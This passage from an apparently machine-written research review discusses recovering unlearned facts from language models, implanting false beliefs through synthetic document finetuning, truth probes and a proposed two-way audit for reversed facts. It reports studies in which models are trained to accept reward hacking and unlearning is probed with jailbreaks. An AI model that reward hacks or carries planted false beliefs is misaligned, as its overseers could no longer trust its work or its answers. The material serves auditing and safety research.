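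Less direct questions can also recover facts that a model was supposed to unlearn. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) often recovered such facts without giving the models any new knowledge. For five unlearning methods, it recovered more through multi-step questions than through simple ones in most of the models. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that framing matters too. In one example about Harry Potter, recall rose from 0 to 23.3 percent as the framing tied the prompt more closely to other facts.

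A recovered answer may be inferred rather than stored. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that had apparently unlearned that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still had the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. A second model, acting as judge, could infer the deleted fact from these two. The inference is a good guess rather than a deduction, since an architect can work for a company without designing all its buildings. The guess may harm privacy as much as a direct answer would, but it is weaker evidence of what the first model believes.

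### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Researchers also implant false facts in models, for example to see how a model acts when it mistakes a test for real use. They then have to check whether the model believes these facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures this "belief depth" by testing whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to it when challenged, and whether its hidden states resemble those for true statements.

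Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A persuasive system prompt made the model use the false facts in related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. The model editor AlphaEdit did poorly both on related tasks and under challenge. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles and other texts in which the fact is true, did well on both unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge.

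One of the failures shows why the definition of belief matters. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The model therefore believed the law under the lenient definition but not under the strict one.

In a separate test with Qwen3-32B and six implanted false facts, longer reasoning had almost no effect on how often the model's answers matched them. So when a model repeats a claim after reasoning about it, the repetition is not useful evidence that the claim is true.

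The main evaluations of Slocum and colleagues include no reverse questions, and many of their facts, such as the baking temperature, don't relate two named entities. A model could pass all three kinds of test and still fail reverse questions. SDF may do better here than a single edited sentence, because thousands of varied documents are likely to mention a fact in both orders, but this guess needs testing.

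A model can pass a wide range of questions about a belief and still not learn from later training as the belief would predict. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to teach a model that reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, is acceptable. The model endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and under challenge. Jose and Stastny expected the belief to stop the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when later training taught it to hack. Instead, its misalignment scores ended up between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the SDF documents. SDF did steer later training as intended when it taught a new association instead of overriding an old one. The reward hacking result concerns an attitude more than a fact.

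Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to treat any fact inside a special tag in its prompt as true. They use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes the fact. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 to 86 percent after training on 10,000 other facts. When a user pushed back, the belief was weaker than with ordinary SDF. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt improved the results, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. Reverse questions would also become harder to trust if developers trained on the ones an auditor uses.

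*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that implanting a fact doesn't make it easier to audit a model's beliefs, because checking whether the implant worked takes essentially the same methods as finding out what an ordinary model believes. In both cases, the model may be playing a role or may answer differently in another context.

### Truth probes and reversed statements

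A truth probe is trained to tell true statements from false ones, and it seems to offer a way around unreliable answers. To be useful for relations, it should classify "Mary is Tom's mother" and "Tom is Mary's son" the same way.

The closest studies don't test this. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) checked whether probes carry over to negated statements and to statements joined by "and" or "or". For the joined statements, it counted a probe as successful if its AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, was above 0.5. That is a low threshold, since guessing would give 0.5.

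Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reports that a direction fitted to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B separated true from false ones with an AUROC of 0.981. On negated statements it scored 0.079, which means it ranked a false statement above a true one about 92 percent of the time. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements, so the information was there, but the first direction ranked those statements in reverse.

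This paper is by one independent researcher and covers models with under 4 billion parameters, mostly on a single dataset, but its finding about negation agrees with earlier work by Bürger and colleagues. It also finds that the best direction differs between relations, such as a person's native language and a place's continent. These findings are a good reason to test probes on reversed statements, but they don't predict the result, because negating a statement changes whether it is true and correctly reversing it doesn't.

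Even a truth probe that scored both versions alike would not show that the model can produce Tom's name when given only Mary's. Both sentences contain both names, so the probe has the same weakness as a multiple-choice test.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. A reversed statement could then score lower just because its wording is rare. Results also depend on the choice of probe. In the work of Slocum and colleagues, ordinary truth probes mostly classified SDF-implanted falsehoods as true. Probes trained to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements detected most of them, except the most plausible ones. But these probes may have detected something other than disbelief, since the invented documents use more words for surprise than ordinary web text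 does.

### The false-reversal control

To detect an undirected link between Tom and Mary, an auditor can test the correct statements alongside versions with the roles swapped:

| Statement | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Mary is Tom's parent | True |
| Tom is Mary's child | True |
| Tom is Mary's parent | False |
| Mary is Tom's child | False |

*Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023) used a two-statement version of this test. For an asymmetric relation, a model got credit only if it accepted (A, r, B) and rejected (B, r, A). A model that answers "true" at random with probability q passes with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25 percent. With all four statements, the maximum is 1/16, or about 6 percent.

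The study counted a relation as asymmetric if at least half of its triples were asymmetric. An auditor needs to check every pair, because the swapped statement may also be true for some pairs in such a relation.

The swapped statement also has to be plausible. Qi and colleagues left out relations such as "native language" because no language has a person as its native language, so a model could reject the swap without knowing anything about the person. Parent-child relations are better, especially if the names and dates don't reveal who is older.

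A fifth statement about an unrelated pair, such as "Mary is Ben's parent", helps explain why a model failed. A model that accepts every statement will accept this one too, while a model with an undirected link between Tom and Mary should reject it.

### A two-way audit

The following procedure combines published tests with steps inferred from the evidence above. Each inferred step is labeled as such. The combination is also an inference, not an established method.

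1. Choose asymmetric relations with a plausible swapped form, as Qi and colleagues did. List every correct answer to the reverse question, so that naming Mary's other child doesn't count as an error. (The list is an inference.)
2. Put the fact in the prompt and ask for it both ways. Strong models can often do this, as Jeon and colleagues note, so a failure probably means that the question is unclear or that the model doesn't understand the relation, and the auditor should drop the item. (Using this as a filter is an inference.)
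3. Remove the fact from the prompt and ask open questions in both directions without reasoning, with more than one wording and repeated answers, as in WikiProfile. Each question needs a new conversation, so that one answer can't supply the next. (The last point is an inference.)
4. Change the relation word but keep the starting name, for example from "Who is Tom's mother?" to "Whose child is Tom?" As in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, this tests the inverse relation without changing the order of the names.
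5. Ask multiple-choice questions in both directions. If the model's probabilities are available, also compare the correct name with equally common names when the prompt lists no options.
6. Run the false-reversal control on statements, and ask an open question that invites the same mistake. "Who is Mary's parent?" should not produce "Tom". (The open version is an inference.)
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with written reasoning, and keep these results separate. If the reasoning lists several people and checks each one's mother, the model has searched forwards. If it doesn't, that possibility remains. (Reading the reasoning this way is an inference.)
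8. For an edited or unlearned fact, run everything before and after the change. Ask about the old answer as well as the new one, and include questions that take several steps. (Applying all the tests before and after is an inference.)

Results should be recorded for each fact. If a model scores 80 percent in each direction, it could be getting anywhere from 60 to 80 percent of the facts right both ways. Cost is not a serious obstacle, at least for steps 3, 5 and 7. Calderon and colleagues estimate that fully profiling a frontier model on WikiProfile costs around 500 dollars.

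The interpretations in the next table are inferences too.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions right both ways, swapped statements rejected | Belief on the strict reading, for the questions asked | Whether the model has one shared fact or two entries |
| Open questions right both ways, swapped statements accepted | The model connects the two people | Whether it confuses their roles or tends to say "true" |
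| Right forwards, wrong in reverse, right in multiple choice | Belief on the lenient reading | Whether a weak reverse link exists, since the model may check the options forwards |
| Right in reverse only with reasoning | The model can reach the answer | Whether it recalled the answer or searched for it |
| New answer forwards, old answer in reverse | The edit is incomplete | Which answer the model will use in another task |
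| Wrong forwards after unlearning, right in reverse | The removal failed | Whether the model stored the reverse fact separately or worked it out |
| Wrong on everything | The model doesn't produce the fact under these conditions | Whether the fact is gone from the weights |

The last row matters most to anyone who has to certify a deletion. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried to bring back facts that the model Yi-6B had unlearned. It failed with rephrased prompts, a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions), five worked examples from the deleted material, and weights stored at lower precision, but succeeded with further training. A two-way audit using only questions would have found nothing in that model. To claim that a fact is gone from the weights, an auditor would also have to retrain a copy, preferably on some of the deleted facts, and test it on the others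 so that the retraining doesn't supply the answers.
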